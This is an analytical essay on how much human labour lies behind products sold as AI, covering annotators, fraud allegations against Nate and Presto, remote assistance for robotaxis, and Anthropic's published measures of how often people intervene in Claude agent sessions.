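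Academic publishing adds a delay. Posada told Hendrix (2026), in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, that the pandemic forced him to collect his data remotely in 2020 and 2021. He conducted his main interviews between February and August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the book came out in October 2026. The delay doesn't affect his account of what a Venezuelan family did in 2020, but it matters for the publisher's claim about "today's so-called AI" because the interviews describe work on systems now several generations old.

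### What interviews can't measure

A worker with an excellent memory and no confidentiality agreement may still see only part of what a system does. Sarah Roberts interviewed content moderators in Silicon Valley, the Philippines and elsewhere for *Behind the Screen* (2019), and documented the psychological harm of judging material that users had reported. Moderators like these know a great deal about the posts that reach them but much less about the rest.

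A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a filter decides most posts alone and passes the doubtful ones to a moderator with a provisional verdict. Its overall error rate before anyone corrects it is

*P*(error) = *P*(passed on) × *P*(error | passed on) + *P*(kept) × *P*(error | kept).

Suppose the filter sends 2 percent of posts to the moderator, and she finds its verdict wrong in 60 percent of them. She might reasonably call it useless. If the filter is wrong on only 0.5 percent of the posts it doesn't send her, its overall error rate is about 1.7 percent, but if it is wrong on 20 percent of them, the overall rate is about 21 percent. The moderator would give the same interview in both cases, because she never sees those posts. Her testimony could make the filter look much worse than it is, or it could leave out most of its errors.

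Fieldwork is also poor at predicting how a system will handle a new task, because an ethnographer sees only the tasks that come up during the visit, under the conditions of that workplace. If a warehouse robot needs help with torn boxes all summer, that is good evidence that it struggles with torn boxes, but researchers would have to test it with glass bottles to learn how it handles those.

Later versions of an AI system may need different human help or none. Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* describes annotators in sub-Saharan Africa who outlined every contour of an object by hand, and in videos had to keep adjusting the outlines. Then developers introduced machine-learning software that automated part of the job. Annotators interviewed the year before would have accurately described work that was about to change.

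Fieldwork is least able to show what would have happened without the labor. The Venezuelan family's best-paid task disappeared from Hive in early 2021. The client may have had enough labels by then, found cheaper workers, or given up on the product. These explanations imply very different things about what the system could do, but the family would have seen the same empty task list in each case. Someone would have to observe a running service when its helpers don't respond to find out whether it needs them, and train another model without the annotators' data to find out whether their work was necessary.

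### Repair work that benchmarks leave out

Ethnographers can observe work that test scores usually leave out. A benchmark usually gives a system tasks that someone has already prepared, with clear instructions and known answers. In a real office, somebody has to find the right file, notice that the customer meant a different product, check the result and apologize when it is wrong. AllDone's phone agents did this kind of work, and so do Kirk's colleagues. A test of AllDone's software alone would have missed much of what made the service usable. The practitioners Sambasivan studied also learned that a model can do well on clean data and fail once it is deployed.

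The effect can be large even when a system is accurate. Suppose a tool drafts 100 product descriptions and gets 95 right. A person needs 30 minutes to write a description and 10 minutes to check one. Since nobody knows which five drafts are wrong, the staff must spend 1,000 minutes checking all 100, then 150 minutes rewriting the bad ones. That is about 38 percent of the 3,000 minutes they would need to write everything by hand. If the tool reliably flagged the wrong drafts, they would need only the 150 minutes for rewriting, or 5 percent.

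A high benchmark score doesn't show that a system can run unattended. Ethnographers are more likely than engineers to notice help that nobody records, such as an owner moving the chairs before a robot vacuum starts.

But researchers can count repair work, and how much of it remains depends on the system and the time. They also need to compare it with the repairs that people's own work requires. Editors checked human writers long before AI, and Kirk's team had to investigate each error because a writer might have made it. If the AI tool and the writers needed the same amount of correction, researchers could learn little from it about whether the tool was less independent than the writers.

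The two methods would work better together. An ethnographer could spend a few weeks learning what the helpers do, including things they no longer notice themselves, then list the interventions for the company to record. For tasks where a mistake does little harm, the helpers could wait ten minutes before stepping in, to see whether the system recovers by itself or stays stuck. This would help separate help the system needed from help people gave because they were there, which neither a benchmark nor an ordinary interview can do.

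### From labeled pedestrians to a car that can't drive alone

People often draw conclusions too quickly about what AI can do from the data work behind it. Brown University's *Brown student maps the hidden global labor powering AI* (2026) describes an interactive map that links 13 labeling companies with 141 corporate customers and data work sites in 31 countries. The student's adviser, the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, says of AI, "It's all humans underneath." The map can show that a company buys labels from a firm with workers in a certain country, but not what the company's product does without human help.

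Take the version of this inference that concerns self-driving cars:

1. Annotators labeled the pedestrians in the pictures that trained the car's software.
2. So the car can't drive alone.

The conclusion doesn't follow without another premise, something like "a machine that learned to recognize things from people's labels still needs people whenever it has to recognize them". Once stated, this premise is easy to check against how the software works.

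During training, an algorithm adjusts the software's weights until its boxes around pedestrians closely match the ones annotators drew. When the car is on the road, its onboard computer applies those weights to new camera images, which the annotators don't receive.

Annotators couldn't label pictures fast enough to guide a car as it drives. If a camera takes 10 pictures a second and each takes 30 seconds to label, an hour of driving produces 36,000 pictures, which would take 300 hours to label. The company would need 300 people working at once for every camera on every car, and each label would still arrive 30 seconds after the picture was taken, too late to avoid a pedestrian stepping into the road. A person might instead steer the car remotely, but labeled training pictures aren't evidence of that.

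The missing premise is also false for older machines. In the 1990s, banks began using neural networks to read the amounts on checks. The networks had learned from handwritten digits that people had labeled, and they read new checks without those people's help.

Weaker premises could also make the labeling relevant, but each needs its own evidence. The annotators may have seen very few people in wheelchairs, so the car might stop and request advice when it encounters one. To test this, researchers would need to know how often such cases occur and what the car does when nobody answers. The labels may also go out of date, and a company could measure the decline by testing an unchanged old version each month on new street scenes. Or the labels may be wrong, as in a data cascade. The car might then be too dangerous to drive alone, which is a serious finding, but it wouldn't mean that somebody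 else was driving.

Fieldwork can suggest specific tests. If the instructions told annotators to skip pedestrians more than half hidden by a parked car, a tester should have a dummy step out from behind a parked car. Annotators may also remember cases the instructions didn't cover and how they handled them while being timed.

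## Products presented as AI that people were running

People can type in a shopper's address or a hamburger order quickly enough to pass for software, though they can't label pictures fast enough to steer a car. US authorities have accused two start-ups, Nate and Presto, of using people to enter orders while telling investors that AI was doing it. Investigators could read the companies' internal messages and data, so the legal records include facts that no single worker could have known, such as the share of orders that people handled.

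### Nate's one-tap checkout

Albert Saniger founded Nate in 2018. The company promised that when a shopper tapped "buy" on a pair of sneakers in its app, AI would select the size, enter the address and payment details on the retailer's website, and confirm the order. Nate charged $1 per transaction, according to The Information, which first reported doubts about the company in 2022. Saniger raised more than $40 million.

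In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Saniger, Nate's CEO, with securities fraud and wire fraud. They allege in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) that the app's automation rate was "effectively zero percent" while he was telling investors it ran on AI. Hundreds of contractors at a call center in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. Nate had acquired AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but it never worked consistently. Saniger allegedly restricted access to an internal dashboard that showed the true rate and told people the data was a trade secret.

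The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, sued Saniger at the same time. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), an investor asked him in February 2020 how often a human had to get involved. Saniger replied that automation succeeded 93 to 97 percent of the time, and more than 99 percent for Nate's target customers. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually every order at the time. In June 2021 an employee messaged him that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

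An employee of one fund tested the app by buying something through it before the fund invested, and the purchase appeared to go through as promised. But Saniger allegedly kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of investors' email addresses so that workers could rush those orders. A successful test purchase therefore did not show whether software or a person had completed it.

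These are still allegations. MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges over AI* (2025) records his plea and a $250,000 bond that lets him live in Spain. In June 2026 the law firm Quinn Emanuel said both cases were in their early stages, with pretrial motions in the criminal case due in September and a status conference set for November 5. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) describes this as the first case about false AI claims to head toward trial instead of a settlement. Apart from the government, two people with direct knowledge of Nate's practices told The Information that workers had entered the data for a significant portion of its 2021 transactions. Their claim is weaker than "effectively zero" but compatible with it.

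### Presto and the non-intervention rate

Presto Automation sold a voice system that took orders at fast-food drive-thrus. The evidence is firmer in this case because the company itself disclosed the role of its human agents in late 2023, after learning of an SEC investigation. The SEC (2025) issued an order that Presto accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

Presto's first units ran on another company's technology. It began installing its own version in September 2022, which worked as follows:

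1. Software converted the customer's speech into text.
2. The text appeared in front of an agent in a place such as the Philippines or India.
3. The agent entered the order into the ordering system.
4. Software converted a confirmation into speech for the customer to hear.

In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto claimed that its product eliminated human order taking. The version then in use outside the company needed a human agent to enter every order. In June 2023 Presto began testing a more advanced version that could complete some orders alone, but agents still had to enter about 70 percent of orders.

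Presto also told investors that its "non-intervention" rate was above 95 percent, but it counted only interventions by restaurant staff. An order that an agent in Manila typed in from start to finish still counted as one without intervention.

Presto's later disclosures show how much it could overstate the share of orders that software completed alone. In December 2023 Presto put its average non-intervention rate at 85 percent, and it wrote on its website that about 30 percent of orders at its test locations needed no human agent. If a test location matched the average and took 100 orders, restaurant staff stayed out of 85 and remote agents stayed out of about 30. Software therefore completed between 15 and 30 alone, depending on how many of the 15 orders that staff took over had also involved an agent. A restaurant with the original version could report the same 85 percent even if software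 completed no orders alone.

The rate was useful to restaurant owners, who wanted to know how often their own employees had to stop and take an order. Presto argued that the owners didn't care whether its system used people. But investors had reason to care, because a product that needs a human agent for every order gets more expensive to run with each new restaurant. Presto could also have raised the rate by hiring better agents, without improving the software.

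One Presto executive warned colleagues in October 2022 that talking about an automation rate implied there was no supervision. Another objected in January 2023 that they were telling investors about 95 percent accuracy when "AI is doing NONE of the work". That slightly overstated the problem, since the software did the listening and talking, but a person did the part that customers thought of as taking the order. Gizmodo noticed that the company later quietly changed its wording. In August 2023 Presto still claimed to take over 95 percent of orders "without any human intervention", but four months later it claimed up to 95 percent "without any restaurant staff intervention".

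### Amazon's stores and humanoid robots

Amazon disputes a report about how much its Just Walk Out stores relied on human workers. Cameras and shelf sensors in the stores record what customers pick up, and Amazon charges them after they leave. In 2024 The Information reported that about 1,000 people in India worked on the system, and that in 2022 they had reviewed roughly 700 of every 1,000 sales. Amazon called the account inaccurate. It said the workers mainly labeled video to improve the software and checked only a small minority of purchases, when the system was unsure, but it gave no figure for that minority. Combs (2025), in *Founder who used Filipino workers instead of AI to run app charged*, describes the stores as "powered by thousands of contract workers" and leaves out Amazon's denial.

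Even if The Information was right, the people reviewing what the cameras had recorded were verifying sales, not impersonating an AI. But a store that needs a person to review 70 percent of its sales depends heavily on people in a way that a store needing help with 2 percent does not, so the missing figure for the share of sales people reviewed matters more than whether their work is called verification or impersonation.

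Robot demonstrations are easier to classify when the company is open about the operators. At Tesla's October 2024 event, many guests couldn't tell that people were controlling the Optimus robots behind the bar, although a voice from one of the robots told a guest that a human was assisting. At another Tesla event, in Miami in December 2025, a guest filmed an Optimus raising both hands to its head just before it fell over backward. An operator taking off a virtual-reality headset would make the same movement, so the video suggests that a person was controlling the robot, but it can't prove it.

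The robotics company 1X began taking orders in October 2025 for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot for household chores. Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal watched NEO fetch water and load a dishwasher very slowly while a 1X employee controlled it for every chore, as the company told her. 1X also told customers that they could book a remote operator for chores NEO hadn't learned, and that the company would use the recordings to train the robot. NEO had almost no operational autonomy in that demonstration, but this wasn't impersonation because 1X didn't present the chores as the work of AI.

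### Builder.ai and the 700 engineers

After Builder.ai, a start-up that had raised money from Microsoft, went bankrupt in 2025, news outlets around the world wrongly reported that its AI, Natasha, had really been 700 engineers in India. Gergely Orosz repeated the claim in his newsletter, The Pragmatic Engineer, then interviewed former employees and retracted it in *Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"*.

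They told him that about 15 engineers had built Natasha's code generator, which the company announced in December 2023. It ran on OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. Whenever a new model came out, engineers tested it on the team's own set of coding problems and switched if it did better. The system wrote tests for a new feature, generated the code, and submitted it only if the tests passed.

Builder.ai did use human programmers. Outsourcing companies in countries such as Vietnam, Romania and India supplied between 500 and 1,000 of them to build apps for its customers. The company sold this service openly, and its 2021 marketing described Natasha as working with a "network of geeks". Orosz thinks the number 700 probably came from this workforce. The Financial Times traced the impersonation story to a post on X by a cryptocurrency enthusiast with no record as a reporter. A finance writer then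 shared it with more than 500,000 followers on LinkedIn.

The story was also implausible. A programmer might need 10 to 30 minutes to answer a request, and no customer would mistake such a slow reply for a chatbot's. By 2024, a programmer under pressure to answer faster would have asked a language model, so a company had nothing to gain by putting a programmer between the customer and the model.

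Orosz's sources have careers to protect, but they gave specific technical details that other former employees could easily contradict. Their account covers only the code generator and doesn't clear the company of other allegations. In 2019 The Wall Street Journal reported that the same company, then called Engineer.ai, relied on human engineers for work it credited to AI. The allegations that led to its collapse in 2025 concerned its accounts, and the estimate of its 2024 revenue was lowered from $220 million to about $55 million.

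People found a large human workforce at a company that advertised AI, and assumed that the workforce was secretly operating the AI.

### Whether the people were a temporary measure

A company might use hidden workers while it builds software to replace them, as Julie Desk did with its scheduling assistant, or because the software doesn't work and isn't going to. Tracking the share of tasks that each version of the system completes without any human involvement distinguishes the two cases.

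At Nate, that share allegedly stayed near zero from 2019 until the middle of 2021. According to the indictment, AI was "always the goal" but "never the reality". In the fall of 2021, before the holiday shopping season, Saniger had engineers build bots, simple programs that could only complete purchases on websites they had been set up for. The SEC acknowledges that Nate then processed a significant portion of orders without manual work. Saniger had told investors that Nate didn't use this kind of automation. Gehan, also writing for The Information, reported that Nate had stopped processing payments and cut most of its staff. The company ran out of money before its AI worked, and it dissolved in January 2023.

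Presto's figures look more like a transition from human labor to automation. Its software completed no orders alone in 2022 and about 30 percent at test locations in 2023. In 2024 the company announced Pure AI, a version that uses no remote agents and hands an order to restaurant staff if it gets stuck. Restaurant Dive asked Presto how it had done this so soon after the company reported that people were involved in 70 percent of orders, but got no answer.

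The chief executive, Gee Lefevre, said in Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes* that he thought the agents had been stepping in too early, which made the software look less capable than it was and kept it from learning to handle unusual orders. If so, the 70 percent figure partly measured the agents' habits, and using people had slowed the automation it was supposed to prepare for. This is plausible, but Lefevre had a product to sell, and he declined to give numbers when he said Pure AI was doing significantly better than the version with agents.

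Presto lost its stock market listing that year, and investors bought the business after a lender foreclosed on it. By January 2026 its system was taking orders for 12 restaurant brands at hundreds of locations, according to Restaurant Business' *Presto raises $10M to fuel its AI drive-thru system*. It has since begun expanding to Dairy Queen franchises in at least 25 states and provinces. The company declined to give Restaurant Business its accuracy rate, and CX Dive couldn't get detailed performance figures for Dairy Queen. Restaurants also bought the product when human agents entered every order, so its growth suggests that they are satisfied but doesn't show how much the AI does on its own.

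McDonald's ended its drive-thru AI trial in 2024, but Revell (2026), in *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus*, reports that Taco Bell has the technology in 38 states. At Checkers & Rally's, AI takes 1.1 million orders a month, and PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026) reports that orders requiring help from the crew have fallen by half since January. The drop probably reflects better software, but this figure, too, counts only help from restaurant staff, so on its own it can't rule out help from people elsewhere.

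### How common impersonation is

Nobody knows what share of AI products are secretly run by people. The Presto record covers one product over a little more than a year, and both Nate and Presto came to light because of what they told investors. A company that hides its workers from customers but tells investors the truth might never attract the SEC's attention, and there is little reason to investigate a product that works as advertised.

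Counting every case of "AI washing", or false claims about using AI, would overstate how often people secretly ran products sold as AI. Quinn Emanuel's survey describes two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, that paid penalties for advertising AI capabilities they didn't have. It also describes an advertising company, Kubient, whose former chief executive allegedly made up results for its fraud-detection software. None of these cases involved people posing as a machine, and often the company just had less AI than it claimed.

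### Signs that people are doing the work

Outsiders can look for several signs of impersonation, though none will reveal every case. Delay is the most obvious. Nate sometimes placed orders hours after the customer tapped the button, although Saniger had told an investor that an average order took 10 seconds. Longer waits at night in Manila or on Philippine holidays would be stronger evidence. But Presto's agents worked in real time, so a driver at the speaker wouldn't have noticed a long wait. Delays can also come from software, since some language models now work on a problem for hours.

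Estimating how many workers a product would need can show whether people could be running it. If an agent needed two minutes to enter each of Checkers & Rally's 1.1 million monthly orders, the work would take about 37,000 hours a month, or about 230 full-time agents. A contractor could hide that many people in one office building, so the size of the business alone doesn't rule out people posing as the AI. A popular chatbot has too many users for this to be possible. If a billion people asked one question a day and a person could answer each in a minute, the company would need about 2 million people working eight-hour shifts every day, and the answers would still arrive too slowly.

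A price per task far below what human labor could cost is also good evidence that software is doing the work, unless investors are covering the losses. Suppose a contractor earning $3 an hour needed five minutes for each Nate purchase. The labor would cost 25 cents, so the $1 fee wouldn't have shown that people were doing the work.

Outages can be the most revealing sign that people are running a product, because they remove the workers without anyone planning a test. PhilSTAR Life's *Tech CEO charged with fraud as his 'AI' shopping app is allegedly* (2025) quotes the indictment on a natural disaster in the Philippines in October 2021, which left Nate with a backlog of purchases. Saniger allegedly responded by having an employee set up a second call center, in Romania. A storm can also knock out a data center, so an investigator would need to know where the company's servers were. Conversely,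 if a product supposedly runs on one company's language model but keeps working normally while that model is down, a backup model or a person must be doing the job.

A buyer or investor can test for hidden human labor instead of waiting for a storm to reveal it. Nate's VIP list could work only because the company knew who was testing its product. Someone who placed several hundred orders at once, from unfamiliar accounts and when it was the middle of the night in the Philippines, would have learned far more than the fund employee who made a single purchase. The buyer could also ask how many tasks were completed without any person intervening, regardless of where that person works or who employs them.

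## How much remote help self-driving cars receive

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often people remotely help their self-driving vehicles. According to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, all seven companies refused to say. They did explain how the help works, and Waymo has published enough about its staffing to show the maximum share of driving time that its helpers could cover.

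### What happens when a car requests help

Every company except Tesla says that its staff only advise. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the helpers of Aurora's driverless trucks to dispatchers who give information to a human driver. Waymo's agents don't watch a car until it sends a request, which Waymo's letter to Markey describes roughly like this:

1. The car's software encounters something ambiguous, such as an obstacle in its lane, and sends a request. It may do this even when it could confidently proceed.
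2. The request goes to a free agent whom Waymo has certified for that kind of problem.
3. The agent answers a question about the scene or suggests a path.
4. Meanwhile the software stays in control of the car. It usually resolves the problem before the agent replies.
5. If the advice arrives in time, the software compares it with current conditions and follows, delays or rejects it.
6. The agent returns to the pool and takes the next request, from whichever car sends one.

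The whole exchange takes seconds on average. In one case Waymo filmed, an agent suggested a path and the car waited to take it because a bicyclist was about to cross. Waymo also has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but the company says nobody has used it outside training.

Tesla's staff can also drive a car remotely as a last resort, according to Tesla's letter. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. During this teleoperation, the car isn't driving itself.

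Tesla has reported three crashes with a remote operator in control. One operator drove up a curb into a metal fence in July 2025, and another hit a construction barricade in January 2026. Neither car had passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In the third crash, in May 2026, an operator moving a car out of a dead-end road at 2 mph hit a hidden tree stump, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026).

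Electrek points out that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but those reports cover only collisions. The three crashes could have come from ten takeovers or ten thousand, and Tesla hasn't disclosed how many there were.

### What the companies told Markey

Waymo and May Mobility said that how often their cars receive remote help is confidential business information. Waymo also argued that the raw number of requests isn't material, because its cars resolve the vast majority before an agent answers. That is a good reason to publish both the number of requests sent and the number of answers used, but Waymo published neither. It did say requests per mile have fallen over time.

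Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6 percent now. The drop suggests that its software has become much better at getting around these obstacles. But it doesn't show how much help the cars receive overall, because Motional didn't disclose the total number of interactions.

Most of the companies did give figures for latency, the time a signal takes to travel between vehicle and helper.

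| Company | Where helpers work | Can they drive the vehicle? | Reported latency, in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | No | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 from the vehicle, 80 back to it |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Yes, up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | No, except for the unused 2 mph tool | 150 in the US, 250 abroad |
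| Zoox | United States | No | At worst 333 |

Markey's office sees the range as a safety problem and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 35 mph a car travels about 13 feet in 250 milliseconds, so a person steering it from the Philippines would be reacting to an outdated picture. But the research is about remote driving, and his office acknowledges that nobody has established what latency makes advice dangerous. A quarter of a second matters much less when the car has already stopped and the agent needs several seconds to study the scene. Latency matters most for Tesla, whose staff can drive the cars remotely, but the company gave no latency figure.

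The report also criticizes Waymo for being the only one of the seven companies with helpers overseas, who need a local driver's license but not an American one. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, Markey has asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to investigate the industry's practices and is working on legislation.

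### The school bus in Austin

All seven companies assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, followed such advice on January 12, 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account. The car, with nobody inside, stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. It sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and there was no crash.

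Markey's office wondered whether the agent lacked an American license or saw outdated information. Both seem unlikely, because the agent was in Novi, Michigan, and a delay of a fraction of a second can't explain the answer if the arms were still out when the car drove by.

The incident shows a gap in the companies' assurance. A car can reject a path that would hit a bicyclist because its sensors detect the bicyclist. But when the software requests help because it can't identify what its sensors detect, it has much less information for checking the answer. Here, the car had correctly stopped on its own, and the human advice made it less safe.

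Software was also to blame for some of these incidents. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a defect that sometimes let cars set off again before a school bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. Waymo updated the software, but International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new investigation on November 6, covering 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents NHTSA is examining happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. To tell how far the software was at fault, investigators will need to know how many of them involved wrong advice.

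### Who is driving

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that a person who tells a car the color of a traffic light is doing part of the driving. Waymo had told a Senate hearing that an agent's advice is just one additional input. Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to a modern car's computer, and nobody doubts that the person pressing it is driving. He would judge the car and its helper by whether they are safe enough together.

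The companies say the car does the driving. Its software steers, brakes and avoids collisions the whole time, even while it waits for advice, and the car is designed to pull over if the connection fails. Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe even if nobody answers a request. *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?* argues that frequent requests for help aren't about safety, even though they sound bad.

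The companies are right that the cars do their own steering and braking, since nobody could do either through advice that arrives seconds later. But Koopman is right that people sometimes make decisions that count as driving, and in Austin the agent's answer determined whether the car broke the law. His measure is also the one a passenger should care about. Waymo reports that over 127 million miles, its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. Those cars had helpers available, so the figure doesn't show how safe they would be without help. Judging how independently the cars work requires a separate figure for how much help they receive.

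### A ceiling on the help

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any given time. In February 2026 they supported 3,000 vehicles, which drove over 4 million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week. A week has 168 hours, so:

- 3,000 vehicles / 70 agents = about 43 vehicles per agent
- 70 agents × 168 hours = 11,760 agent-hours a week
- 400,000 rides / 11,760 = about 34 rides per agent-hour
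- 4,000,000 miles / 11,760 = about 340 miles per agent-hour

Waymo didn't give an average speed, which is needed to convert miles into driving time. At 15 mph, a plausible figure for city traffic, 4 million miles take about 267,000 hours. If every agent were always busy with exactly one car, they could help for 11,760 of those hours, or about 4 percent. At 10 mph, they could help for at most about 3 percent of driving time, and at 20 mph, about 6 percent. The true share is probably well below these maximums because agents wait between requests, the 70 agents include the team that deals with crashes and the police, and some requests only concern whether a car is clean.

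This means people can't be secretly driving Waymo's cars. At 15 mph, an average of about 1,600 cars would be on the road at any moment, far too many for 70 people to steer.

The number of agents isn't enough to determine how often the cars need help. If each request took 30 seconds of an agent's time, 70 agents working constantly could answer about 1.4 million a week, which is one every three miles or three to four per ride. But the agents might also spend most of their shifts waiting. Waymo's figures are compatible with both possibilities, so this upper limit doesn't provide the number that Markey requested.

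The calculation also leaves out most of the people who keep the service running. Waymo employs or pays for mechanics, electricians, cleaners, depot security staff and professional drivers who test its technology, and it says that remote agents are a relatively small part of this workforce. Most of these workers don't help a car during a trip, but those who fetch stranded cars do, and the 4 percent figure doesn't include the time they spend doing so.

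### Cruise's figures from 2023

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, was more open. In 2023 the New York Times reported that Cruise staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, responded that the cars received remote help 2 to 4 percent of the time. According to Teslarati, he said the newspaper's figure counted how often cars started a remote help session. According to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*, a company spokesperson said there was typically one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, and that cars often started a session before it was certain that they needed help. At 15 mph, a session every 4 to 5 miles means one every 16 to 20 minutes, and 2 to 4 percent of that time is roughly 20 to 50 seconds per session.

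Waymo's cars may well need much less help than Cruise's did, but the published figures don't establish this. Waymo has 43 cars per agent, compared with Cruise's 15 to 20, but Waymo's number includes cars that are parked or charging. If about 1,600 are driving at a time, each agent supports about 23 of them, which is close to Cruise's ratio if Cruise counted only cars on the road. Waymo's ceiling of 4 percent is also no lower than the top of Cruise's range.

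Waymo's fleet has grown since February, reaching at least 3,800 vehicles in September, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). Herger extrapolates from the San Francisco Bay Area to estimate that Waymo provides about 4 million rides a month. If Waymo still had 70 agents on duty, each would support about 54 vehicles, but it may have hired more agents as it added cars.

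### When too many cars need help at once

Remote help can be essential even when it takes up a tiny share of driving time. Suppose a robotaxi drives 12 hours a day and gets stuck once, and a remote agent frees it in 30 seconds. That is 0.07 percent of its driving time. Without agents, a fleet of 3,000 such cars would be stranded in traffic 3,000 times a day, each time until somebody arrived.

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote human agent for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up.

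According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters heading to two fires, including the one at the substation. So a car that stops for lack of advice may endanger other people even if its passengers are safe.

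Help that normally takes seconds can take minutes to arrive when many cars need it at once. If 1,400 cars send a request at the same moment and 70 agents need 30 seconds for each, the last car waits 10 minutes. It may need help again at the next dark traffic light. Stanford CIS, a law and technology center at Stanford University, noted that some robotaxis were also blocking others. Agents might then have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats every car separately. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman said that regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

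Some of the dependence came from Waymo's caution. The company had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, and after the blackout it began giving cars information about power outages so they could cross dark intersections more decisively. Waymo didn't say how many of the 7,000 crossings had involved an agent, so it is unclear how many of the stalled cars could have crossed without help if the software had allowed it.

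The blackout is strong evidence for the continuing-dependence argument, because the service failed the same day that live help ran short. It doesn't support the origin argument, because the shortage was of agents, not of the people who had labeled the cars' training data.

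## Usage records of software agents

The self-driving car companies refused to tell Markey how often people help their vehicles, but Anthropic has published detailed figures for its software agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on two sets of records. One comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, where the company can follow a session from start to finish. The other comes from its API, through which other companies' products use Claude. There Anthropic sees only separate actions, or tool calls, such as editing a file or sending an email.

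### How long Claude Code works before it stops

Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the cutoff for the longest 0.1 percent of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It then fell slightly while the number of users doubled.

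Turn length is a poor measure of autonomy. A short turn may only mean that the job was small. A faster model also finishes the same job sooner, so if Claude wrote 2.5 times as fast, a 50-minute turn could shrink to 20 minutes with no more human help. A stuck agent can work through a long turn and achieve nothing. The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that they partly reflect how much work users were willing to hand over. Benchmarks, which measure task length differently, also suggest that models could handle longer jobs than most users gave them.

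Counting human interventions is more direct. Among the company's staff, the average number per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate suggests that staff weren't just letting more failures through, although Claude also judged which sessions had succeeded.

Interruption rates can also mislead, because a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is less autonomous. Experienced users interrupt about 9 percent of turns, compared with about 5 percent for newer users, but they also let Claude act without approving each step in over 40 percent of sessions, compared with about 20 percent. Users who approve every step can object before Claude acts, so they have less need to interrupt. Claude also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it.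 About 12 percent of its stops are requests for missing passwords or access, which a human contractor would also need.

Anthropic had Claude examine almost a million tool calls made through its API and judge from the surrounding text whether a person was involved. A person appeared to be involved in 73 percent of them. Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported a person where there was none, so the company treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits. But Anthropic can't see what customers do with the results, and a person may later review the work of an agent that seems to act alone. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than 73 percent.

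The sample also counts actions instead of agents, so a coding agent that edits 500 files counts as much as 500 agents that send one email each. Anthropic can't join API requests into sessions or reliably tell real work from tests, so the 73 percent doesn't show how long any agent ran without help. People were involved in 87 percent of the simplest actions but only 67 percent of the complex ones. If people were mainly rescuing agents from hard problems, one would expect them to be more involved in the complex actions, though approving every step also becomes impractical when there are hundreds.

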